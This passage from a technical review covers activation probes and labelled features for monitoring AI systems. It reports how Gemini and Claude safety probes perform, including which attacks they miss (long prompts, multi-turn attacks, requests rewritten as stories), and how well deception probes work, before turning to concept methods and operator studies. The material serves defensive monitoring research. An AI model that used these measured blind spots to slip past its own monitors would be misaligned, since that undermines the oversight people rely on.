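In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar experience with probes for harmful intent in prompts. In an early version of their training data, only the harmless prompts included questions. They noticed this because one of the best features responded to question marks, and they removed this and other formatting differences before the main comparison.

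That comparison used 4,046 training examples and 3,850 test examples from other datasets, with new wording intended to disguise harmful requests or make harmless ones look suspicious. A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the shifted data. No single feature could fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the raw probe on the shifted data. However, the features may have contributed to the raw probe's success, because they had helped to clean its training data.

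Part of the features' weakness came from the reconstruction. The team compared a linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations x̂ with one trained on the originals. The probe on x̂ scored 0.0018 lower on familiar test data and 0.048 lower on the shifted data, so the usual test on familiar data would have missed nearly all of this drop. Fine-tuning the autoencoder on chat conversations reduced the drop on shifted data to 0.039.

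Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoder had failed to learn the right concepts or whether "harmful intent" combines too many concepts for a few features to capture. They decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority but keep them for investigating datasets and unexplained failures.

### Cases in which features did better

Tillman and Mossing, at OpenAI, found that probes on about 1,000 selected features of GPT-4o outperformed probes on its raw activations. They pooled each feature by taking its maximum over the tokens. Their tasks included detecting harassment, violence and incorrect answers. Adding a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" to the text and then probing the raw activations worked better still, but this required an extra run of the language model.

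Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, reports a similar advantage in a commercial system. The Japanese technology company Rakuten wanted to detect names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, the developers trained the probes only on artificial messages. The feature-based probes lost less accuracy than the raw-activation probes when applied to real messages, and Rakuten deployed the feature-based ones.

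The features also helped with Japanese text and with incorrect labels, but not on English-only data. Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference from earlier studies, including a larger distribution shift and an autoencoder with fewer features, but its experiments do not show which matter. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task matched the feature-based probes on one measure and beat them on another, so the deployment is not evidence that features were the most accurate option. The report also gives no results on how readable the features were.

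More recent work has not reversed the general pattern. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared features with raw activations as inputs to probes for detecting deception in Gemma-2-27B. Features gave no clear improvement overall, though they helped some probes in a setting that combined deception with pressure to cause harm.

### Probes in deployed models

Google has deployed probes in live versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that informed this deployment. The probes had to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and long prompts were the greatest difficulty. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, but the long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code.

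A probe that averages over tokens can miss a short harmful request in a long text. Suppose 20 harmful tokens score 6 each and every other token scores −1. In a 50-token prompt, the average is (120 − 30)/50 = 1.8, which is above an alarm threshold of 0. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is almost exactly −1. If the harmful tokens are next to each other, the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens is 6 in both prompts.

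However, using the highest score gives harmless text more chances to trigger an alarm. If one harmless window in a million triggers a false alarm, and the windows are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 0.004% for a 50-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt.

The test results show both problems:

| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks |
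|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Probe using the highest window score | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| One probe using the highest token scores | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

The researchers selected the probe in the third row for further work. It combines attention with windows of ten tokens. Its overall error was close to the prompted language model's, and it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of requests that another model had rewritten as stories. It also raised false alarms on 6.7% of harmless questions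 about computer security.

The method that reduced errors with the least computation was to run the probe on every prompt and send only uncertain cases to a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash checked about 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower error than either monitor alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide.

Anthropic tested a similar two-stage system on live traffic, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The first stage is a linear probe that reads all layers of Claude and updates its score with every token. For a model about the size of Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate small language model.

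The company ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a second model, and the combined score flagged 0.05% of all traffic. In a million exchanges, that would mean about 55,000 closer checks and 500 refusals. The system used about a fortieth as much computation as checking every exchange with the earlier classifier. These figures do not show how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful. In a separate test, the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, so the second stage is important for reducing false alarms.

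### How much activations add to the text

A probe on a language model's activations may learn little more than which words are suspicious. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested this on 15 language models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, using reworded harmful and harmless requests. Linear probes applied to activations at the end of the request did about as well as classifiers given only a numerical summary of the text from a separate model. An older activation monitor did worse in every model than a classifier based on word frequencies.

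Reading the activations just before the reply worked better. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught 44% of harmful requests, while the models refused 32%. But the score from these activations largely tracked whether each model was going to refuse, so it would be least useful when a model has no tendency to refuse.

These results are far below the 0.999 that Smith and colleagues measured, which is a reason to distrust any single shifted test set. Mishra and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Schwarz in which probes had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.69 on pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same topic. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes mixed results for deception probes. In several studies they matched or beat monitors that read the text, but in another they did not help an automated auditor find problems.

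### Rules over named elements

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built from 23 named "cognitive elements", such as "threaten", "build trust" and "payment tools". The researchers wrote the list themselves rather than taking the names from a sparse autoencoder. They collected about 300 examples of each element and trained a small network to recognise the elements from a language model's activations. For each token, the network gives every element its own probability, and these need not add up to one, so all of them can be low.

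A person then combines the elements into rules. The rule for phishing, in which a scammer tricks someone into revealing information, is:

create content AND (tell the user to click OR ask the user to provide something OR personal information)

Rozenfeld and colleagues also define a graded score for rules that require several elements: the geometric mean of the elements' probabilities. Two elements at 0.9 give a score of 0.9. If one falls to 0.01, the score drops to √(0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09, so one strong element cannot make up for a missing one.

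On nine types of misuse, the rules had an average AUC of 0.99 and almost no false alarms. A classifier trained directly on activations to recognise the nine types had an AUC of 0.97 and a false-alarm rate of 7%. The difference was greatest for phishing, where the direct classifier raised false alarms on 35% of harmless conversations and the rule on none. The monitor added 0.21 milliseconds per token to the language model's 31.8.

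This is the best evidence here that a labelled design can also improve detection, but it has weaknesses. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the nine sets of test conversations, so the two may share a style. On ordinary conversations from two other collections, the false-alarm rates were 0.8% and 8.8%. The comparison changed the training data and the classifier as well as the labels, so it does not isolate the benefit of splitting misuse into elements.

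These rules are especially prone to false alarms in long conversations because, in most of the experiments, an element counted as present if it had appeared anywhere in the conversation. If someone asks for help with a birthday invitation and later mentions their home address in an unrelated request, the conversation could satisfy the phishing rule. A shorter window would avoid this but could miss a scam that unfolds over many turns.

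The elements need names because nobody could write the phishing rule without knowing what "element 8" and "element 20" stand for. Names also let readers find faults in a rule before using it. For example, the rule for election propaganda is "create content AND electoral politics", which a neutral article on how to register to vote would also satisfy. An engineer could add a condition without retraining if a suitable element already exists. A new element needs new examples and another round of training.

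### Combining detection with diagnosis

If the only goal is to detect a known problem with little computation, a raw-activation probe is usually the better choice. It needs no autoencoder, it can use information that labelled features leave out, and it has worked at the scale of Gemini and Claude. Labelled features are more useful when someone has to investigate an alarm, check the training data, or adapt a policy to a new use.

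A team might want both, with a raw probe to raise the alarm and named features to explain it. The explanation can then leave out most of what caused the alarm. Because the probe is linear, its score splits exactly into a part from the rebuilt activations and a part from the reconstruction error:

w · x = w · x̂ + w · (x − x̂)

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split one deception probe's total score of 3.84 into 1.00 from the activations reconstructed from features and 2.84 from the reconstruction error. The features could therefore account for only 26% of the score. Removing 50 features chosen to reproduce the probe's output changed 32.7% of its decisions on the reconstructed activations, but only 2.1% on the original activations. A monitor that explains its alarms by naming features should also report the share of the score that the features don't account for.

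Another option is to train the detector on the named features alone, as *HalluSAE* (2026) does to predict false statements by language models. A logistic regression on a few selected features gives each one a visible weight, and their contributions add up to the full score, but the detector cannot use any signal outside those features.

### What carries over to small networks

Averaging also weakens signals in images, but less than in long text. If a distant pedestrian activates two of the 196 positions in a 14 × 14 channel, averaging reduces the signal by a factor of about 100, compared with tens of thousands for a request hidden in a million tokens. Keeping each channel's maximum, as TRIM does, would preserve more of the signal. The satellite's windows always contain 16 samples, so length is not an issue.

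The warning about weak baselines should also apply to monitors for cameras and reaction wheels. For language models, a fair test includes a classifier that uses only the text. The equivalent is a simple monitor that uses only the image's brightness for a camera, or only the telemetry for a reaction wheel. Hidden cues in the training data are just as likely, for example if all the injected faults start at the same point in a window.

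The compute savings and error rates measured on language models do not transfer to vision or telemetry networks. A probe needs far less compute than a large language model, but a small vision network may have no such compute-heavy alternative monitor. Many usefully named features describe topics or language, which have no counterpart in wheel telemetry. A language model also cannot name a telemetry feature only by reading passages of text.

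Training a useful autoencoder may also be harder with little data. Tillman and Mossing used 136 billion tokens before fine-tuning, whereas the satellite study had 850,000 normal windows. But smaller autoencoders are possible. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trained one with 2,048 features on 500 robot runs, and *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) applies the method to networks that drive a car directly from sensor data.

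For a satellite with a short list of known faults, separate linear probes may be more promising than a sparse autoencoder. If the monitored layer has about 4,000 inputs, five probes, each named after one fault shape, would take about 20,000 multiplications, compared with roughly 330,000 for the peephole. As with the elements in *GAVEL*, all five scores could stay low when nothing is wrong. Capelli and colleagues did not compare peepholes with such probes, so it is unknown which would name faults more accurately. The satellite would still need its separate anomaly score to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

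## Tests of whether the labels describe what the network uses

A probe or a peephole could name every fault correctly and still describe information that the network ignores. High accuracy is therefore not enough to show that the label "step fault" next to an alarm gives the reason for the alarm, although readers may assume it does. There are three separate claims: that an engineer can predict the label from the activations, that the label is correct for the current input, and that the network uses the corresponding information. A label is faithful if the third claim is true, although some researchers use that word differently.

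### A "boat" label that responds to water

Suppose a delivery drone has a small network that decides whether it can land. In one layer, the activation w is 1 over water and 0 over land, and the activation u is 1 if the picture contains a boat. The output score for landing is 1 − w, so u has no effect on it.

An engineer collects 100 photos with boats, 95 of which show water, and 100 photos without boats, 10 of which show water. A "boat" label based only on the network's activation for water is right for 95 + 90 = 185 of the 200 photos, or 92.5%. But it is wrong for a boat on a trailer and for an empty lake. The network's decision depends on water rather than boats, so it stays the same if the engineer paints out the boat in a photo of a lake.

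A label that reads u would be correct for every photo, even though the network would not use u. To show that the network uses a piece of information, someone has to change that information inside the network, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the output changes.

Successfully predicting a label from a layer's activations is especially weak evidence that the network uses the concept if the layer keeps most of the information in the input. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can find the concept in the image itself, so a network that only copied its input would also pass the test. The usual remedy is to allow only a linear classifier, which cannot do much processing. The same concern applies to the satellite autoencoder, because its latent vector has as many values as the window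 of telemetry.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced a test of whether an already trained network uses a concept in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. An analyst collects pictures of the concept, such as stripes, and some random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets' activations in one layer. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept. Some of the experiments used only 30 pictures from a search engine.

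The analyst then calculates how a class score h responds when the activations a move a tiny step along v:

S = ∇h(a) · v

Here ∇h(a) lists how quickly the score changes with each activation. If S is positive, more of the concept raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures for which S is positive. A classifier will find some direction even between two random sets of pictures, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random pictures. They reject a concept if its TCAV scores do not differ significantly from 0.5.

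For the drone, ∇h is (−1, 0) with respect to (w, u). The label that reads u has v = (0, 1), which gives S = 0 and correctly shows that the network ignores boats. The label that reads w has v = (1, 0), which gives S = −1, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that boats count against landing. The test can show that the network uses a direction, but not whether the direction is labelled correctly.

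Sorting pictures by how closely they match a vector helps check the vector's label. When Kim and colleagues sorted photos of stripes by their match to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes, so the vector may have captured business suits.

S can also have the wrong sign. Suppose brightness n raises two activations equally, and a concept of strength c raises only one of them:

a₁ = c + n

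a₂ = n

The best classifier computes a₁ − a₂, which cancels the brightness, so v points along (1, −1). If the score is h = a₁ + 2a₂, S is negative (1 − 2 = −1), even though more of the concept raises the score. If the concept examples and random examples are equally bright on average, the direction from the random average to the concept average is (1, 0), which gives the correct, positive sign.

*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found this kind of error in practice. Vectors from a standard linear classifier could produce arbitrary TCAV scores. In a test with known concepts, they gave VGG16 a negative sensitivity to "wing" when the true sensitivity was positive. Vectors that describe how the activations change with the concept did better. The results also vary with the choice of random examples (*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, 2025) and the choice of layer (*Explaining Explainability*,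 2024). Part of the instability arises because TCAV counts only the sign of S, so a value barely above zero counts as much as a large one. *α-TCAV* (2026) addresses this problem.

### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts, such as "wet road" and "vehicle ahead", and then computes its answer only from that list. In principle, this forces the network to use the labels and lets a person improve the answer by correcting a wrong entry.

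An entry can carry information beyond what its name describes, which is known as concept leakage. Suppose "wet road" should be yes or no, but the network passes on a number, and anything above 0.5 counts as yes. Training might lead the network to output 0.8 for a wet road with a vehicle ahead and 1.0 for a clear wet road. The entry is then always correct, and the car brakes when it should, even if the list has no "vehicle ahead" entry. If an operator changes 0.8 to 1.0 to confirm that the road is wet, the change removes the information about the vehicle.

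*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) measured leakage on MPI3D, a set of images with known properties. The models had to identify an object's shape. The named concepts were mostly poor clues to the shape and did not include the object's horizontal position. The researchers estimated how much of the uncertainty about that position the concept entries could remove, beyond what the true concepts revealed.

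Another version was trained with a penalty for leakage. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the entry towards 3 for yes and −3 for no, and grows with the squared distance from that target. This leaves little room for the entry to convey shades of meaning through small differences in value, such as 0.8 versus 1.0.

| Model | Shape correct | Uncertainty about position removed |
|---|---|---|
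| Ordinary network | 100.0% | 35.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 99.9% | 28.1% |
| With medium penalty | 46.0% | 6.7% |
| With high penalty | 24.9% | 0.0% |

Every bottleneck in the table predicted the named concepts with 100% accuracy. So a model can predict every concept correctly and answer almost perfectly, while most of its success depends on information outside the named concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy above what the best possible predictor could achieve from the true concepts. If 24.9% is close to that maximum, the ordinary bottleneck exceeds it by about 75 percentage points. But a model that doesn't exceed the maximum could still be leaking, because its other mistakes can offset the accuracy it gains from leakage.

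The penalty reduced accuracy less on photographs. With the high penalty, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5% for bird species and from 73.8% to 70.5% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, though, the penalty reduced the extra information only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues also found that correcting several concepts in an ordinary bottleneck could increase the error, as in the wet-road example.

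*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes extra information about other concepts from extra information about the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured both in four designs, with one training run each. A standard bottleneck scored 0.052 for information about the answer and 0.012 for information about other concepts, while a design called ECBM scored 0.002 and 0. But ECBM computes its answer from the image and bypasses the concepts, so its low scores do not mean it uses them properly.

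### Bottlenecks added to a trained network

A post-hoc bottleneck leaves the original network unchanged. Engineers train a small projection from the network's activations to named concepts, then a new classifier from the concepts to the answer. The concept labels can come from a separate set of images or from a vision-language model, which matches images with text.

A classifier that uses only the labelled values can be highly accurate even if the labels are meaningless. Suppose the network has two activations, and an engineer computes "stripes" as 0.3a₁ + 0.8a₂ and "wings" as 0.9a₁ − 0.5a₂, with randomly chosen weights. These two equations determine a₁ and a₂, so the classifier can reproduce any decision that the original network made from them. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) shows that this can work even with far fewer random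 concepts than activations, if the activations vary in only a few independent ways. On CIFAR-100, bottlenecks with real concepts were only marginally more accurate than random ones of the same size.

A more direct test used Elements, a dataset of artificial pictures in which every object has a known shape, colour and texture. The test compared the trained classifier with a fixed rule that maps the true concepts to one of 36 classes. The rule cannot adapt to concepts that have the wrong meaning.

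| Source of the concept labels | Concepts correct | Answers correct: trained classifier | Answers correct: fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures like those in the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Visually different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier's results did not reveal any of the failures. With Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text descriptions, the fixed rule barely beat the 2.8% expected from guessing. The detector often failed to recognise concepts that were present. The 85% accuracy for its concepts is less impressive than it looks, because most concepts are absent from a picture of a single object. A projection that rarely reports any concept can therefore still be right most of the time.

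Random labelling errors did little damage because, unlike systematic errors, they tend to cancel out during training. If a vision-language model labels every picture of water "boat", the projection will learn that association.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no concept labels from the task. They train a classifier to distinguish the activations of the concept pictures from those of the task pictures. The more easily it separates them, the less reliable the concepts are likely to be. This measure correlated above 0.9 with the actual errors across their four sets of pictures.

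In the study, concepts are "faithful" if they match the true concepts in the task. This tests whether the concepts are correct, but does not show that the original network used them.

### Changing the background

Schwalbe and colleagues tested whether concept labels depend on what surrounds an object. They trained linear classifiers to mark where a concept appears in an image, using the activations of seven image networks and two datasets with 20 and 50 concepts. They then cut out the objects and pasted them onto photos of places. They scored the predictions by dividing the area where the prediction and the true outline overlap by the total area the two cover.

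The baseline was the same objects on arbitrary pasted backgrounds, so artefacts of the pasting should largely cancel out. The "boat" label scored 14% higher than this baseline on water, 18% higher on fields and 21% higher on open land, but 38% lower in front of machinery. So "boat" does not simply stand for "water" in these networks. Plain backgrounds probably make most outlines easier to find.

The evidence for a general problem with road scenes is weak, although the paper describes them as a consistent and alarming source of errors. In the published figures for the 20 concepts in one dataset, the average drop on roads was 2.4%, and 15 concepts got worse. When the researchers trained a classifier on each image and averaged the resulting vectors, the average drop was only about 0.5%, and nine concepts improved. Drops for particular concepts, such as 6.8% for "car" with the standard method,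 could still matter to a designer.

Some drops may also come from imperfect test images. "Potted plant" did 16.5% worse in front of gardens, which may contain plants that the true outline leaves out. The researchers tried to filter out such backgrounds but acknowledge that some remain.

Training the classifiers on objects with random backgrounds improved their performance on new backgrounds, with little or no loss on the original photos. One replacement background per image was enough. If a label still fails after this training, the cause may lie in the network's activations rather than in the examples used to define the concept.

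### Right answers from wrong concepts

A system can also learn the wrong concepts because they lead to the right answers, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Suppose a system that adds handwritten digits is trained only on 2 + 8 = 10 and 0 + 6 = 6. It could read the first pair as 5 and 5 and the second as 3 and 3, and still get both sums right.

In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) describe a car that confuses pedestrians with red lights. It should stop for both, so its decisions look perfect. If the rules change to let an ambulance cross red lights in an emergency, the same confusion could make the ambulance drive at a pedestrian.

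DeepProbLog predicts concepts with a neural network and then applies fixed logical rules to them. On a digit-adding task, its F1 score was 0.94 for the answers but 0.06 for the concepts. On artificial driving scenes, it scored 0.80 for the answers and 0.49 for the concepts. Under an emergency rule, its answer score fell to 0.62, while that of an ordinary network without built-in rules fell from 0.93 to 0.47.

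Newer methods have improved on some of these results. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) give the system labelled examples and identify concepts by their distance from those examples in activation space. With one labelled image for each concept, DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 0.04 to 0.96 on digits and from 0.25 to 0.94 on patterns of shapes and colours. The labels account for much of the gain, because ordinary pretraining on altered copies of the same labelled images reached 0.91 on the patterns, though only 0.55 on the digits. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) also reports more accurate digit concepts and better estimates of their uncertainty.

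Real driving images remain much harder. With 126 labelled images, Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method raised the concept score only from 0.08 to 0.16, and the results varied widely between runs. In the shape-and-colour task, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled example, and to 0.42 when two had none. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) concludes that the most effective remedies require costly human labelling.

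Satellite fault tags come from labelled faults, not from the success of a later decision. But whether the recovery worked would still be a poor test of the tags. If "noise" and "spectral change" both lead to a switch to the spare wheel, a successful switch does not show which tag was correct.

### What this means for tags made from clusters

The network's output does not depend on a peephole's tags, so changing every entry in the tag matrix U would not change the output. Leakage through the tags therefore cannot affect the decision. However, U records only how often tags and clusters occur together, so the design itself gives no reason to think that the network uses what the tags describe.

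The clusters may not match any single concept either. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022), which groups images by their activations, states that real data and clustering algorithms are too messy for a perfect match.

Suppose a team has 100 examples each of steps and offsets, but 80 of the steps and only 20 of the offsets occurred while the wheels were spinning fast. If the clusters capture only wheel speed, 80% of the examples in the "fast" cluster are steps. In service, the wheels then spin fast for a month, and 10 steps and 10 offsets occur. All 20 faults get the tag "step", which is wrong for half of them.

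Adjusting U for how common each fault is would not help here, because steps and offsets are equally common in both periods. The adjustment works only if each type of fault is still distributed across the clusters as it was in the labelled examples, and here the offsets have moved to another cluster.

Capelli and colleagues avoided an obvious link of this kind by injecting every fault type into recorded normal telemetry. But they prepared the examples used for U and the test set the same way, so their results do not show how the tags would perform with a different mix of faults. Real faults may also depend on operating conditions; a worn bearing, for example, might cause trouble mainly at certain speeds.

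### Tests that would support a stronger claim

Interventions on the activations give the most direct evidence of use. Fault injection makes them fairly easy, because the engineer has a clean and a faulty version of the same window. If x is the faulty window's activation vector, and v and v_clean are the two corevectors before rescaling, the engineer can replace the part that the peephole reads:

x_new = x + Q′(v_clean − v)

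(This leaves out the row of Q′ for the constant 1.) The rest of the network then runs on x_new. Suppose the fault was an offset on wheel 2. If the network uses the information behind the tag, the reconstruction of wheel 2 should change more than that of the other wheels. A change of the same length in a random direction should not have this effect. If the reconstruction hardly changes, the peephole is capturing information that the decoder does not use. The mixed activations may be unlike any in the training data, so the engineer should repeat the test on many windows.

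An untrained copy of the network, with random weights, provides another control. If summaries of its activations can be used to identify faults just as well, the labels describe the telemetry rather than anything the network learned. This could realistically happen, since Kim and colleagues cite research in which maps of influential pixels looked similar for trained and random networks.

The engineer can also shuffle the tags among the labelled examples and recalculate U. With five equally common tags and large clusters, every entry should be close to 20%, and the tags should be right about one time in five. If the real tags are right much more often, chance is an unlikely explanation. But a score that uses the tags only to detect problems could remain good after shuffling if the clusters are very small, as in one layer of the CIFAR-100 experiments. Each cluster would get a different random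 mixture of tags, which could preserve much of the information about the clusters, as random concepts do in a post-hoc bottleneck.

A team can test how the tags handle unexpected faults by leaving one fault type out of the clusters and U. For example, it could withhold slow drifts, then record which tags they receive and whether the novelty score rises. It could also withhold one combination of fault and wheel, such as offsets on wheel 3, while keeping offsets on the other wheels. If the peephole still identifies the fault as an offset, the tag does not depend on having seen that fault on that wheel.

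Changing the operating condition is the equivalent of changing the background. The team can inject the same fault when the wheels are spinning slowly, when they are spinning fast and when they are changing direction, then report each tag's accuracy separately for each condition, because an average could hide a tag that works only at low speed.

### When a correct tag is enough

A tag can help with diagnosis even if it does not explain the network's decision. If an operator wants to know which wheel is failing, a "wheel 2" tag that is correct 95% of the time under service conditions is useful even if the autoencoder raised the alarm for another reason. This is a good defence of labelled summaries when the operator knows each tag's error rate and can check the telemetry before doing anything irreversible.

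Capelli and colleagues want the tags to indicate the shape and probable source of a fault, and for this the tags only need to be correct. They also want the tags to reveal when the network gives too much weight to particular channels. That is a claim about the network, so it requires evidence that the network uses what the tags describe. Without that evidence, the bias towards the first wheel cannot count as a discovery about the autoencoder. An investigator who cites a tag as the cause of a wrong decision needs the same kind of evidence, as does an engineer who retrains the network to correct a flaw that the tags seem to show.

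If only correctness matters, a classifier that reads the telemetry directly could also supply the names, and the better choice would be whichever makes fewer mistakes within the satellite's time and memory limits.

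## Human studies and safety rules on readable monitoring

A tag that is usually correct can still do harm if it leads an operator to switch off a healthy wheel, so the value of readable output depends on how people use it. In experiments, people often respond faster when software describes a fault and suggests a remedy, but they also make more mistakes when its advice is wrong. The EU's AI Act will require logs and human oversight for some systems, but its articles on these subjects do not mention activations or semantic labels.

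### One alarm, three displays

Suppose a satellite is running four reaction wheels and needs three healthy ones. Friction suddenly rises in wheel 3, the monitor raises an alarm, and an operator on the ground has to switch off the faulty wheel. Checking one wheel's telemetry takes two minutes and always shows whether that wheel is healthy.

| Tag on the display | If the operator checks first | If the operator acts at once |
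|---|---|---|
| "Wheel 3" (correct) | Finds the fault in 2 minutes | Switches off the faulty wheel |
| "Wheel 1" (wrong) | Finds wheel 1 healthy, then finds the fault after 6 minutes on average | Switches off a healthy wheel, which leaves two good wheels and the faulty one |
| None | Finds the fault after 5 minutes on average | Has no particular wheel to switch off |

If the tag is correct with probability p and the operator always checks, the search takes an average of 2p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 4p minutes. This is less than five minutes whenever p is above 25%, the accuracy of a random guess. With a tag that is correct 90% of the time, the average is 2.4 minutes.

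A mediocre tag does little harm if the operator always checks it. But if the operator skips the check on 30% of alarms, even a tag that is right 90% of the time will lead them to switch off a healthy wheel after 3% of all alarms. False alarms are worse, because a peephole with one tag per wheel shows a wheel's tag even when all four wheels are healthy.

### Explanations can make errors harder to notice

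In the 2021 study *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants predicted apartment prices with the help of a model. Participants who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. Seeing the workings also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

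Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, used three datasets and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People and AI did better together than either alone, but explanations of the AI's answers did not increase this gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

Later experiments come closer to comparing a wrong tag with no tag. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave tutors and people recruited online a set of decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion made the wrong choice significantly more often than a control group that saw no suggestion. This was true whether the suggestion came as a bare label, written reasoning or highlighted text.

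The online recruits followed wrong suggestions more often than the tutors did in three of the four AI conditions. In the fourth, which gave written reasoning without highlighting, the two groups did not differ significantly. Experienced satellite operators might likewise resist a wrong tag better than novices, but the tutors still followed some wrong suggestions despite their expertise.

In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people were significantly better at judging when to rely on the AI if they were shown how certain it was. Written explanations brought only a small, non-significant improvement. A satellite display could similarly show how often each tag has been correct in tests. The peephole's own percentages would not work for this because they are not reliable probabilities.

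*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes from several studies that designers should match the form of support to the task, since no single form works best everywhere. It also warns that fluent but incorrect explanations from language models can hide errors. This is a reason to be cautious about turning a peephole into a well-written paragraph, which might look more trustworthy than the tags it is based on.

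Too little trust can be just as harmful. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives the example of a drone pilot who ignores a valid warning of radio jamming and loses the aircraft, while a pilot who believes a false warning aborts the mission needlessly. One proposed remedy for hasty decisions is a "cognitive forcing function", which makes the user pause and think before deciding. In the wheel example, the display could hide the tag until the operator has opened the telemetry. The operator would save less time but make fewer unchecked decisions.

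### Plant operators with and without fault support

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) measured what participants did after an alarm in a simulated chemical plant. The study had 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, in four groups of 23. Group 1 had a basic alarm system and paper procedures. Group 2 also had a filter for non-critical alarms, and group 3 had the filter and on-screen procedures. Group 4 had all of this plus an AI system that detected the fault early, described its possible consequences and listed recovery steps adapted to the situation. The analysis covers 87 of the participants.

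Each person dealt with three faults. In the first two, a failed controller or a failed nitrogen supply lowered the pressure in a methanol tank. In the third, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and the operator had to spend 18 minutes keeping a reactor from overheating while a colleague in the field fixed the cause.

With the two tank faults, group 4 reacted and recovered faster than group 3, had fewer alarms and performed better overall. With the nitrogen failure, group 4 also set the pump more accurately and had less serious outcomes. These measured improvements are the best evidence here that readable support can help people handle a fault.

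In the alarm flood, the AI system made almost no difference. Of ten measures, only the number of acknowledged alarms differed significantly between groups 3 and 4. If the ten measures were independent and the system had no effect at all, at least one would still differ at the 5% level about 40% of the time. (The paper states that recovery was faster in all scenarios, but its comparison of these groups includes recovery times only for the first two.)

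One possible reason is that people cannot absorb advice while dozens of alarms are sounding. Another is that the control-room operator could not repair the cooling system, so knowing more about the fault was of limited use. The filter did help during the alarm flood, when group 2 made significantly fewer errors than group 1. Group 4 also had the filter, which left less room for further improvement.

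The experiment cannot separate the effect of describing the fault from the effects of early detection and recovery steps. A peephole provides only a name, so it would probably help less than the full system. The comparison between groups also does not test wrong advice, which is how a readable monitor could do the most damage.

### A test with named concepts

*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) comes closer to testing a labelled summary on people. Its concept bottleneck model, CONVAD, detects defects in photos of products. In an online study, 32 people saw a photo, a prediction and an explanation from CONVAD or one of two vision-language systems, AnomalyGPT and Anomaly-OV. They judged whether the prediction was correct and whether the explanation helped, giving 582 responses.

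The study counts an explanation that a person found helpful as "effective" if they judged the prediction correctly and "misleading" if they judged it wrongly. People found Anomaly-OV's explanations slightly more helpful, but the explanations were also substantially more likely to mislead them. A survey of helpfulness alone would not have shown this risk.

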